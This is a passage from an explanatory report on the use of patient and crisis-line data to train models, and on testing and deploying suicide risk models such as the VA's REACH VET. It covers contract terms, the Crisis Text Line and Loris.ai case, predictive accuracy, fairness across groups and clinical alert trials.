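But the court agreed with Dinerstein that the university's deal with Google could plausibly count as a sale under HIPAA, whose definition includes indirect payment. In exchange for the data, the university had received a permanent licence to use Google's trained models and their predictions. Its privacy notice had promised to get written permission before any sale. Dinerstein still lost because he hadn't shown financial loss.

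In 2023 the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, according to *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), a summary on the case-law site Midpage. It ruled that a broken promise without concrete harm doesn't entitle someone to sue in federal court, and that the risk of re-identification was too speculative, so it did not decide whether the exchange was a sale. The lower court's reading still matters for providers because regulators can enforce HIPAA without a patient having to prove harm.

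Neither case gives patients rights in a model trained on their records. The contract mostly decides who controls the model, and a provider can easily end up with less control than it expected. The University of Chicago's licence covered only "internal non-commercial research purposes". On its face, that wording would not have let the hospital use the model to treat the patients whose records trained it.

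### Reading a vendor's contract

The hypothetical provider should go through the scribe vendor's contract clause by clause. The middle column gives typical wording, not quotations from a particular contract.

| Clause | Wording to question | Safer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | "To provide and support the services" | A list of tasks, such as drafting notes, with everything else ruled out |
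| Product improvement | "To improve our products" | No training of models for other customers without a separate signed agreement |
| De-identified reuse | "Vendor may use de-identified data for any purpose" | No reuse, or a stated method, purpose and list of recipients, with a ban on re-identification |
| Retention | "As long as reasonably necessary" | A number of days each for audio, transcripts, logs and backups |
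| Subcontractors | "Vendor may share data with trusted partners" | A named list, the same limits for everyone on it, and a right to object to additions |
| Audit | "Vendor will supply a security summary" | A right to inspect access logs and lists of training data |
| Deletion | "Vendor will delete customer data" | A deadline and a signed certificate covering copies, backups and datasets made from the records |
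| Models at the end | "Vendor retains all rights in its technology" | For each model, whether the vendor deletes it, hands it over or keeps it |

The clause on de-identified data needs the most care. A vendor handling records for a provider may de-identify them for its own use only if the contract allows it. Once the records are properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies to them, and the contract may be the only limit on how the vendor uses them.

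HIPAA also defines a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and postcodes. This data is still protected health information, even if a vendor calls it anonymous. A provider may share it for research, public health or health care operations under an agreement that bars the recipient from identifying or contacting patients.

#### Wording that has caused trouble

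The licence in *Dinerstein* shows the risk of accepting something valuable in return for data. If a vendor offers the provider a $200,000 discount in exchange for identifiable records, the discount could count as payment for them. The provider should ask a lawyer about any free software, shares or discounts tied to data access.

Vague promises can also be unenforceable. The University of Chicago promised in its form to make "all efforts" to protect privacy, and the court held that this was too indefinite to enforce. A more specific promise, such as "The vendor deletes audio after seven days", is one that someone can check.

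The contract also has to match what the provider tells patients. HIPAA lets a provider charge a researcher the reasonable cost of preparing data, but the university's notice promised to get written permission for all sales. The court read that promise as stricter than HIPAA.

Deletion clauses often cover records but not the models trained on them. A vendor that adapts a general model to the provider's notes can usually keep the changes in a separate version and delete that version later. But if it mixes the notes into the training data for a model it sells to all its customers, it can't cleanly remove their influence from that model. The provider therefore has to require a separate version before training starts.

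### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers have exchanged text messages with people in crisis since 2013. It used past conversations to train volunteers and to work out who needed a reply first. Nancy Lublin, its cofounder and chief executive at the time, said in a 2015 talk that messages containing "numbs" and "sleeve" were a 99% match for cutting. The software could then suggest questions for the volunteer to ask.

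In February 2016, Crisis Text Line's website invited researchers to apply for de-identified conversations and ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever." *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024), by a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the organisation, describes what followed. By 29 July 2017, the promise had disappeared from the website. That November, a for-profit company called Loris.ai was incorporated, and in January 2018 it got a licence to use de-identified conversations, with which it planned to build customer service software. Nancy Lublin ran both organisations.

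The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of Crisis Text Line's board, explained the decision in the blog post *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The helpline needed steady income, and the board had refused offers to buy its data outright. Lublin proposed a separate company that would teach businesses the skills volunteers used to calm people down. Crisis Text Line took a significant stake in the company and gave it controlled access to scrubbed data.

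Some directors hoped for dividends. boyd voted for the plan hoping that teaching more people these skills would reduce the need for a crisis line. boyd also knew that nobody in crisis would read the terms of service, and wrote that "A ToS is not consent".

The news site Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line defended itself by citing a 2019 paper on its research programme and a supportive letter from the privacy group EPIC, neither of which dealt with Loris. EPIC (2022) replied that its letter had been about academic research, and that neither scrubbing the data nor a statement in the terms of service could justify the commercial use.

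On 31 January, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete the data it held. boyd wrote that, with hindsight, the vote would have been no.

*Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* (Trujillo, 2025) gives the fullest defence. Trujillo, then the chief executive, writes that Crisis Text Line never made money from personally identifiable information, gained nothing financially from its relationship with Loris and gave Loris no data after early 2020. Texters must accept a privacy policy to use the service and can have their data deleted by texting one word.

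These are fair points about the scale of the harm, and there is no sign that anyone identified a texter through Loris. But they don't address the complaint that the organisation made an absolute promise and then dropped it. Eysenbach (2025) suggests in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that this was perhaps its "cardinal mistake". The lack of profit is also a weak defence, since some directors had approved the deal partly for the money it might bring in. Neither the 2022 announcement nor Trujillo's letter explains what happened to any models Loris had already trained.

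Crisis Text Line had a data ethics committee of outside experts, but Eysenbach reports that the members who wrote the 2019 paper were apparently not consulted about Loris. A provider's own committee will have the same weakness if it reviews research proposals but not commercial contracts.

### Action by the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online therapy company, agreed to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised confidentiality and then shared users' email addresses and intake information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2024 Cerebral, a telehealth company that treats mental illness, agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar allegations involving nearly 3.2 million people. The settlements also restrict how both companies use health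 information for advertising.

Neither case was about training a model, but in 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. It could seek the same order against a company that trained a model on therapy records after promising not to. However, the FTC has limited power over nonprofits, so many hospitals are outside its authority. The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital over recorded visits may show whether families can themselves challenge the use of their data to train products.

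### Proposals for giving patients more control

Giving patients property rights in their data would reverse the result in *Dinerstein*, since using a record without permission would be like taking the patient's belongings. But patients can sign those rights away, and someone seeking an urgent appointment might do so on an intake form. A therapy record also contains the therapist's words and private information about relatives, so it is hard to justify giving one person the right to sell it.

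**Payment** would at least give patients a share of the value. The sums would probably be small. If a vendor paid $500,000 for the hypothetical provider's records, each of its 50,000 patients would get $10. A larger payment would matter most to patients who can't afford to refuse it. Many people with severe mental illness are poor, so privacy would then depend partly on income.

In a **data trust**, independent trustees decide who may use the records and have a legal duty to act for the patients. They have time to read contracts that individual patients would never see. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee good decisions. Crisis Text Line's directors had duties to their organisation, and one was an expert on technology and privacy, yet they approved the Loris deal. Trustees would be tempted to approve similar deals if their trust relied on fees from companies.

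Under **benefit sharing**, a company gives something back to the people whose data it used, such as money for a crisis service or free use of the model. Eysenbach cites guidelines that call for dividing both the benefits and the burdens of research fairly. But the benefit often goes to the institution. The University of Chicago got a licence and Crisis Text Line got shares, which gave each a reason to approve the use of data, while patients and texters got no direct payment.

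**Collective control** gives the decision to people who use the service. The patient-led committee at CRIS, the London research register, shows that this can work for years. But its members can't speak for everyone, and volunteers may be more trusting than people who have been detained or have left care. A majority could also approve a use that mainly harms a minority, though an individual right to refuse gives that minority some protection.

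Of the five, collective control combined with an individual opt-out looks the most practical for the hypothetical provider, because it doesn't require new law or put a price on therapy notes. The provider could reserve seats on the committee for people who have been detained, and rule out commercial reuse in its first contracts. Those contracts should also require the committee's written approval before a vendor starts a new use of the data.

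## Testing a suicide risk model before it is used

With the data and contracts in order, the hypothetical provider can train its suicide risk model. Before clinicians see any scores, the provider has to find out how often the model is right, and for which patients, to judge whether using it is ethical. A risk flag leads someone to phone, question or even detain a patient who may not have asked for help. The more often the flag is wrong, the harder that is to justify. The model may also identify at-risk people in one group much more reliably than in another, so that most of the help goes to the first group.

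REACH VET, the suicide prevention programme at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), is a useful case because researchers have published the model's error rates and the programme's effects on patients.

### How REACH VET picks patients

VHA researchers began with 381 variables from health records. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor, then helped cut these to 61 with a statistical method for dropping variables that add little. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), he explains that adding variables makes a model more accurate at first, but its accuracy then levels off and eventually falls. The 61 variables include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medicines and diagnoses such as depression.

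Once a month, software scores every patient who has used Veterans Health Administration care in the past two years for suicide risk and flags the highest-scoring 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator sees the names on a dashboard and alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch. The clinician may offer more appointments or a safety plan, which sets out what the patient can do and whom to call in a crisis. There is no script for the call, but Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told Government Executive that staff explain the elevated risk to the veteran, offer resources and ask what the veteran thinks.

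According to slides from the Veterans Health Administration, clinicians had already identified as high-risk only 30% of the 0.1% of patients the model ranked highest. The other 70% could be patients clinicians had overlooked or patients the model had wrongly flagged.

### How often the flag is right

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 61-variable model to records from five months of 2018 and checked what happened to each patient over the next 30 days. The table gives monthly averages.

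| Group | Patients | Suicides | Suicides and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,276 | 3.4 | 324.8 |
| Not flagged | 6,270,833 | 175.6 | 1,911.2 |
| Everyone | 6,277,109 | 179 | 2,236 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who later have the predicted event. For suicide it was 3.4 ÷ 6,276, or 0.054%, about one death per 1,850 flagged patients. Sensitivity is the share of all events that occur among flagged patients. It was 3.4 ÷ 179, or 1.9%, so 98.1% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged.

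These estimates are rough because so few flagged patients died. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 0.034% to 0.087%, or from one death per 2,900 flagged patients to one per 1,150. Outreach was already under way in 2018. If it prevented some deaths among flagged patients, the model would look worse than it was, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal.

A PPV means little without a time period, because a vendor could quote different PPVs for the same model by choosing different periods. In the VHA's evaluation of the programme, about 0.28% of flagged patients, or one in 360, died by suicide within six months.

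Overall accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, is no help here because a model that never flagged anyone would classify 99.997% of these patients correctly and miss everyone who died.

### Why a risk 19 times higher can still be low

Harris and colleagues also found that the suicide rate was 19.3 times higher among flagged patients than among the rest. This is consistent with the tiny PPV because suicide within the month was rare in both groups, at about 54 in every 100,000 flagged patients and 2.8 in every 100,000 of the others. A random list of 6,276 patients would have included about 0.18 suicides on average, and the model's list included 3.4, so the model ranks patients far better than chance.

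The general formula shows how much depends on the base rate, which is how common the event is among all patients:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The false alarm rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags. When the event is very rare, even a very low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

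The length of the list also limits the PPV. Even if the list of 6,276 patients had included all 179 who died, the PPV would have been only about 2.8%. Most of the false alarms come from the decision to flag 0.1% of patients when only 0.003% die in a month. Only the gap between 2.8% and the actual PPV of 0.054% is due to the model's predictions. A shorter list would raise the maximum possible PPV, but a real model would then miss even more of the deaths.

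### Counting attempts as well as deaths

The results look better if the outcome includes suicide attempts. Of the flagged patients, 5.2% attempted or died by suicide within the month, about 170 times the rate among other patients. The highest possible PPV also rises to 36%, because there are more events. Even so, 85.5% of the attempts and deaths were among patients the model had not flagged.

The VHA had trained this model only on suicide deaths. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) argue that training on both deaths and attempts is more ethical as well as more accurate. An attempt can leave someone with injuries and lasting stigma, makes a later suicide more likely, and raises the risk for family and friends.

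Meerwijk and colleagues retrained the model on suicide attempts and deaths, using data from 2021, and examined its results for veterans in contact with the criminal justice system, who have one of the highest suicide rates in VHA care. Of those the model flagged, 11.7% attempted or died by suicide within a month, and it missed 55.1% of such events in this group. The original model's figures for a similar group in 2018 were 6.8% and 71.9%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because they tested each model on the same data they had trained it on.

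Some studies report far higher PPVs, often because the base rate is higher. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* (Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues, 2026) reports PPVs of 51% to 58% for the best models at a hospital in Catalonia. In that study, 8.5% of patients had shown suicidal behaviour over more than six years, about 240 times the VHA's monthly rate of attempts and deaths. If REACH VET kept its sensitivity and false alarm rate in a population with that base rate, the formula would give it a PPV of about 93%. A clinician can't use the Catalan figures to estimate how many flagged patients will attempt suicide in the next month.

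### Whether the outreach helps

A model with a low PPV may still be worth using if the care that follows a flag helps patients. That benefit is hard to measure by following flagged patients, because people tend to enter the top 0.1% of predicted risk at a very bad time and many would improve anyway.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) studied 173,313 people and made three comparisons. They measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. They compared that with the change in patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. They then adjusted for how patients just below the threshold for being flagged had changed in each period.

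The programme was associated with a fall of 5 percentage points in the probability of a documented suicide attempt (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them got a new safety plan. The finding on attempts is encouraging but not settled, because the fall was only 2 points before the team adjusted for age and sex, and patients were not assigned to outreach at random.

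The study didn't detect an effect on suicide deaths. It estimated 0.7 more deaths per 1,000 flagged patients over six months, with a range from 0.6 fewer to 1.9 more. Since about 2.8 per 1,000 died, a reduction of up to roughly a fifth remains possible. McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, report that a later analysis also found no effect on mortality. The programme can't reduce the total number of suicides by much. If outreach had prevented every death among flagged patients in an average month of 2018, 98% of that month's suicides would still have happened.

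The VHA treated this evaluation as operations rather than research, so it needed neither committee review nor consent. Without the evaluation, nobody would know that the programme's benefits seem to be fewer suicide attempts and admissions.

### What a weak prediction can justify

Suppose outreach prevents one in ten of the suicide attempts and deaths that would otherwise occur among flagged patients. At the 2018 rates, it would prevent about 32 a month, or one for every 193 people contacted. If the contact is a friendly call offering an earlier appointment, this is a good use of staff time. Most of the other 192 people lose a few minutes, and some get help they wanted for another reason.

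If the flag led to detention, the provider would detain 193 people for each attempt prevented, and about 95% of those detained would not have attempted suicide that month. Detention would also probably lose some of its benefit by adding to the fear of forced treatment, which already keeps many people at risk of suicide from seeing a doctor, as D’Hotman and Loh note in *AI enabled suicide prediction tools* (2020).

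The same reasoning rules out other coercive or damaging uses of a flag, such as calling the police to a patient's home, cancelling a prescription or telling an employer. A clinician who meets the patient may find grounds for stronger action, but those grounds have to come from the assessment. The score shouldn't count as evidence of what the individual patient intends.

Even an offer of help isn't automatically harmless. David Shulkin, who led the VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that providers described veterans asking how the caller knew this was the worst time of their life. Someone who was feeling fine could find the same call alarming, or have a partner overhear it. The offer is defensible if:

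- the patient can decline without any effect on their care;
- the caller can explain in plain words why the service got in touch;
- the contact is private; and
- the help on offer exists and is available soon.

Staff time is also limited. Some VHA coordinators said large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep pursuing veterans who didn't respond. Kessler argues that by applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients, the VHA could, for the same money, reach three times as many of the people who later die by suicide. He is describing his own research, so the figure needs independent testing, but starting with a group that has a higher base rate of suicide does usually mean fewer false alarms.

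The absence of a flag does not justify treating a patient as safe. Harris and colleagues deliberately call unflagged patients "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because many of them are in serious danger. A clinician who becomes less vigilant because the model has not flagged a patient could do more harm than the false alarms do.

### The dispute over women veterans

These averages don't show which veterans get help. In May 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation of the model's 61 variables. The Markup also published it, as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). The model treated being a man, and especially a white man, as a sign of higher risk. It gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. It left out military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault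 or harassment during service, and violence by an intimate partner. Both are linked to suicide among women veterans, whose suicide rate rose 24% between 2020 and 2021.

Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma but excluded it because it was not among the strongest predictors. A VA official later confirmed to Government Executive that being male raised a patient's score, but said the tool prioritised patients at the highest risk, not men as such (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024).

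The VA's reply has some merit. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so any accurate model of deaths will tend to rank men higher. Evidence also suggests that the model did not underrate women's risk of death compared with men's. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) matched veterans who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018 with living patients who had the same REACH VET risk ranking at the same facility. Women made up 4.2% of those who died and 7.7% of the matched patients. If the model had underrated women's risk, their share should have been larger among those who died than among the matched patients.

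But "not a strong predictor" is a poor reason to leave out a variable that mainly affects a minority. Women were 7% of the flagged patients in the 2021 evaluation. A variable that greatly improved predictions for them could hardly change the model's overall accuracy, so a method that keeps only variables that help overall may drop it. Underreporting makes this more likely. About one in three women veterans tell a VA provider that they experienced military sexual trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true share may be more than two in three, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). If so, the records show at least half of the affected women as unaffected, which makes the trauma look less dangerous than it is.

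The choice of outcome also affects whom a model helps. In the Catalan data, where nearly all the events were attempts, women accounted for 60.5% of patients with suicidal behaviour. Training a model only on deaths gives priority to a harm that falls more on men. The provider has to decide whom to prioritise, because statistics can't settle that question.

### What changed in version 2.0

The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and removed race and ethnicity. The VA had also considered adding pregnancy and conditions such as endometriosis. Congress has since passed a funding law for 2026 that encourages the VA to use predictive models to prevent suicide.

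Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the 2026 *BMJ Mental Health* paper on the new model. The developers used 2016 to 2019 records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, including facts about the areas where patients live. The summary reports that the model identifies cases better and has "equitable performance across demographic groups", but gives no figures for any group.

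Without those figures, "equitable" could mean that the model finds the same share of suicides among women as among men, that its flags are right equally often for both, or that it ranks patients equally well within each group. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so anyone who wants to copy version 2.0 should look for sensitivity and PPV by sex and by racial group, with confidence intervals. The first version was already prompting outreach for most of the period covered by the data, so some of the outcomes may reflect the programme itself.

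### How performance differs between racial groups

A 2021 study by Yates Coley and colleagues drew wide attention to racial gaps in two models that predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The models performed well overall on data from almost 14 million visits to seven US health systems. But the reported sensitivity was 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 3% for Black patients, according to The Hospitalist. Coley recommended auditing every model by racial group and delaying the use of any that fails, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

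Later studies also found gaps between racial groups, but not always in the same pattern. In a study by Papini and colleagues, covered by Healio (2023), sensitivity ranged from 7% for patients of other or unreported race to 38% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, at a threshold that left 99% of patients without the predicted event unflagged. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, found one attempt for every 373 White patients flagged and one for every 176 Black patients flagged.

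The Vanderbilt flags were therefore correct roughly twice as often for Black patients. This can mean that Black patients had to be at higher actual risk before the model flagged them.

Some of the apparent gaps may be due to chance. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide* reports differences by race and sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide. A model can also work well in a group that its developers hardly studied, but only testing can show whether it does. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested two published models on patients who were mostly American Indian. One reached an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other reached 0.68, about the same as ordinary screening at 0.66.

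The most recent test is a stronger reason for caution about buying a finished model. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied published models to 755,322 visits at a Massachusetts health system. In mental health clinics, the published model found 3% of the visits that preceded an attempt. Some of the models they tested found none of the attempts among Black patients, though there were very few.

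Josselyn and colleagues also trained new models on local data, and some reached a PPV of 99% in mental health clinics. A provider shouldn't expect the same result, because the team divided the data by visit, so visits by the same patient could be in both the training and the test data. A model can then do well partly by recognising patients from the training data.

### How bias gets into notes and labels

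Some of these gaps begin in the records. Clinicians describe patients differently, and a model that uses their notes learns from those descriptions. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* cites a study in which the odds of a negative description in a patient's notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for others. A word such as "aggressive" may reflect the clinician's attitude as much as the patient's behaviour, but the model treats it as a fact about the patient.

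Unequal access to care also affects the records. Someone who can't afford a psychiatrist has none of the psychiatric diagnoses, prescriptions or admissions that a risk model uses. Coley told The Hospitalist that models can perpetuate disparities by treating past care as a measure of what people needed.

The labels can be wrong too. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as "attempted suicide within 30 days". If a patient survives an overdose at home and never tells anyone, the label will be "no attempt". Even deaths can be missing from a provider's records. According to McCarthy's slides, reports from VHA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among their patients, so the VHA uses national death certificate data. A provider that relied on its own incident reports could mislabel most of its suicides.

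Death certificates are also biased. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research on deaths in 37 US states that found suicides of Black people misclassified as deaths of undetermined intent. This complicates another result from Dimambro and colleagues, in which Black veterans made up 5.4% of those who died by suicide and 11.7% of living patients with the same risk ranking. The model appears to have overrated Black veterans' risk, but if officials failed to record their suicides more often than those of other veterans, at least part of the difference comes from errors in the labels.

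A standard fairness test can't detect this kind of error. Suppose two groups each have 100 suicide attempts in a year, and staff record 80 in the first group but only 40 in the second. The model flags half of the recorded attempts in each group and none of the unrecorded ones. Its measured sensitivity is 50% for both groups, so it passes the test, even though it flags 40 of the 100 attempts in the first group and only 20 in the second.

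### Why removing race may not remove bias

Version 2.0 of REACH VET leaves out race and ethnicity, but its other variables can still carry much of the same information. The first version similarly had no variable for involvement with the criminal justice system. Yet veterans with such involvement made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged, because they differed from other patients on things the model did measure. When Meerwijk and colleagues added a variable for justice involvement, the predictions got neither better nor worse.

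A suicide risk model can disadvantage a racial group even if it doesn't use race. Suppose a model flags everyone with a previous psychiatric admission, and 100 people in each of two racial groups will attempt suicide. In the first group, 60 of them have been admitted before. In the second, which has less access to hospital care, only 20 have. The model flags 60% of the people who will attempt suicide in the first group and 20% in the second.

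Studies outside psychiatry show that the effect of removing race varies:

- *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that a model without race had a sensitivity of 65% for White patients and 54% for Black patients. Adding race made the gap wider, with sensitivity for Black patients falling to 43%.
- *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared several models, and the one that included race had the smallest differences between groups.
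- *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* estimated that dropping race would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

There can still be good reasons to leave race out. Patients may be offended if their score depends on their race, and including race can suggest that racial differences in risk are biological. But the provider should train the model with and without race and compare the results for each group before deciding.

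Another possible remedy is to use a different threshold for each racial group. According to NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color*, this helped inconsistently in the models Coley's team tested and could expose people at low risk to unnecessary intrusion. Lowering a group's threshold flags more people from that group, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying which of them are in danger.

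### Testing the hypothetical provider's model

The provider has to choose a measure of fairness before it sees any results, because it usually can't satisfy every measure at once. In the example below, the model has the same sensitivity and 2% false alarm rate in groups A and B, but attempts are twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts in a year | 100 | 50 |
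| Attempts among flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | 199 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 16.8% | 9.1% |

Both groups have the same chance of getting help when they need it, but a flag in group B is wrong more often. Making the PPVs equal would mean giving up equal sensitivity or equal false alarm rates. Which measure to prioritise should depend on what the flag leads to. If it leads only to an offer of help, the worst error is to miss someone, so the provider should compare sensitivity first. False alarms matter more if the flag leads to anything patients would rather avoid.

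A fairer model can also be less accurate. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model that predicts firearm suicide with one that predicts suicide by any method. The firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold, but the general model identified more of the firearm suicides at the highest threshold. The provider's patient-led committee should have a say in choosing between such models.

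The test should use patients who were not in the training data, keeping all of a patient's visits in the same set. It should also use the most recent year available, since the model will have to work on future patients. The team should compare the model with what clinicians already do, with both methods flagging the same number of people. McCarthy's slides report that 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose answers to a standard question about suicidal thoughts were negative. REACH VET missed 98%, but comparing the two figures is unfair if the question flags many more people.

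Small numbers will limit what the provider can learn. At the VHA's rate, about 17 of its 50,000 patients would die by suicide each year, too few to test the model by group. Attempts are more useful because they are more common. If the provider records 550 attempts a year and a minority group makes up a tenth of its patients, that group might account for 55. If the model finds 22 of them, its measured sensitivity for the group is 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 27% to 53%. To narrow that range, the provider could combine several years of data or ask other services to run the same test. If the range is still wide, the provider should report that it doesn't know whether the model works for that group.

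The managers should also decide beforehand what result would stop the launch, for example sensitivity clearly below the average in any large group. Once they have paid a vendor and trained clinicians, it becomes tempting to call any gap acceptable.

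## Using risk scores in care and reviewing them afterwards

If the hypothetical provider's suicide risk model passes its tests, the managers have to decide who sees a flag, when and in what form, what the clinician does next, and what goes in the record.

### Who sees the flag, and when

*Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* compares two US pilots of the same model. At a Kaiser Permanente clinic in Washington State, the clinician's schedule flagged patients whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt in the 90 days after the visit was in the top 5%. At HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota and Wisconsin, case managers got a weekly list of people in the top 2.5% and phoned them. Staff in both pilots then used the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

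A flag in the schedule is usually seen by someone who knows the patient, but it doesn't help people who have stopped coming. Phone calls could reach them, though the HealthPartners case managers often couldn't get through to people they had never worked with. Managers therefore limited the calls to people who had been active in case management in the previous two years. More calls then ended in a completed assessment, but the programme no longer called many of the people it was best placed to find.

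The same names also kept appearing on the weekly list, including those of people still in hospital, and case managers disliked repeating the questions when nothing had changed. HealthPartners eventually let them use their discretion. A provider should refresh its flags only as often as the underlying records change, and state when a recent assessment makes a new one unnecessary.

The Washington flag picked out some patients whom a questionnaire would have missed. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* reports that the model newly flagged 161 of 4,789 visits over three and a half months. In about a third of the flagged visits, the standard depression questionnaire showed no suicidal thoughts, either because the patient had reported none (25 visits) or because there was no answer on file (29 visits). These figures don't show how many of those patients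 were at risk.

The hypothetical provider could show the flag to the treating clinician before a visit, and give a small outreach team the names of flagged patients with no appointment. Receptionists and billing staff don't need to see the flag. The provider also needs to name a deputy to respond to each flag when the clinician is on holiday or ill. One clinician interviewed about these models worried about being liable if a flagged patient died while the clinician was off sick.

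### Pop-up or passive display: the Vanderbilt trial

The best evidence on how to display a flag comes from a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two displays in neurology clinics. Some patients at these clinics are at raised risk of suicide, but not all the clinics screened for it.

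The model scored every patient at check-in. If the predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was 2% or more, the record system randomly selected one of two ways to alert the clinician. In one arm, a window popped up and a small marker appeared in the patient summary. In the other, only the marker appeared, and the clinician had to hover over it to see the same window. From August 2022 to February 2023, the trial randomised 596 of 7,732 encounters, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

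| Result | Pop-up (289 encounters) | Passive display (307 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly changed clinicians' decisions. But they documented an assessment in only about half of the encounters where they had chosen to make one, so some may have clicked the button without doing the assessment. A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. The passive display therefore did no better than no display, and possibly worse. Clinicians who sometimes got a pop-up may have taken its absence as reassurance, although the trial wasn't designed to test this.

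The ethics committee waived patients' consent after Walsh and colleagues argued that asking for it could prompt an assessment that a clinician who disagreed with the alert would otherwise have decided against. This is a good reason not to ask beforehand in a trial of clinicians' behaviour, but it does not justify keeping patients uninformed afterwards.

The trial can't show whether either display prevents suicidal behaviour. It was too small, it had no randomised group without alerts, and the researchers found no documented suicidal thoughts or attempts in either arm during the next 30 days. The lack of attempts is surprising because the average predicted risk was about 3.3%, so if the model were accurate, roughly 19 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide. Assessments are unlikely to have prevented every attempt, since most patients had no documented assessment. Either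 the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics or the records missed attempts, and a provider copying the design would need to find out which.

### A larger trial without published results

A trial in three US health systems should provide more evidence about outcomes. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to introduce a model in behavioural health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the new tool, in random order. Researchers compare clinics that have it with those still waiting, and each clinic with its own earlier results.

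Normally, a patient who skips the depression questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts may get no further questions. If the model has flagged that patient, the clinician is expected to use the Columbia scale anyway. The protocol leaves later treatment to the clinician's judgement. The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, per 1,000 visits within 90 and 180 days.

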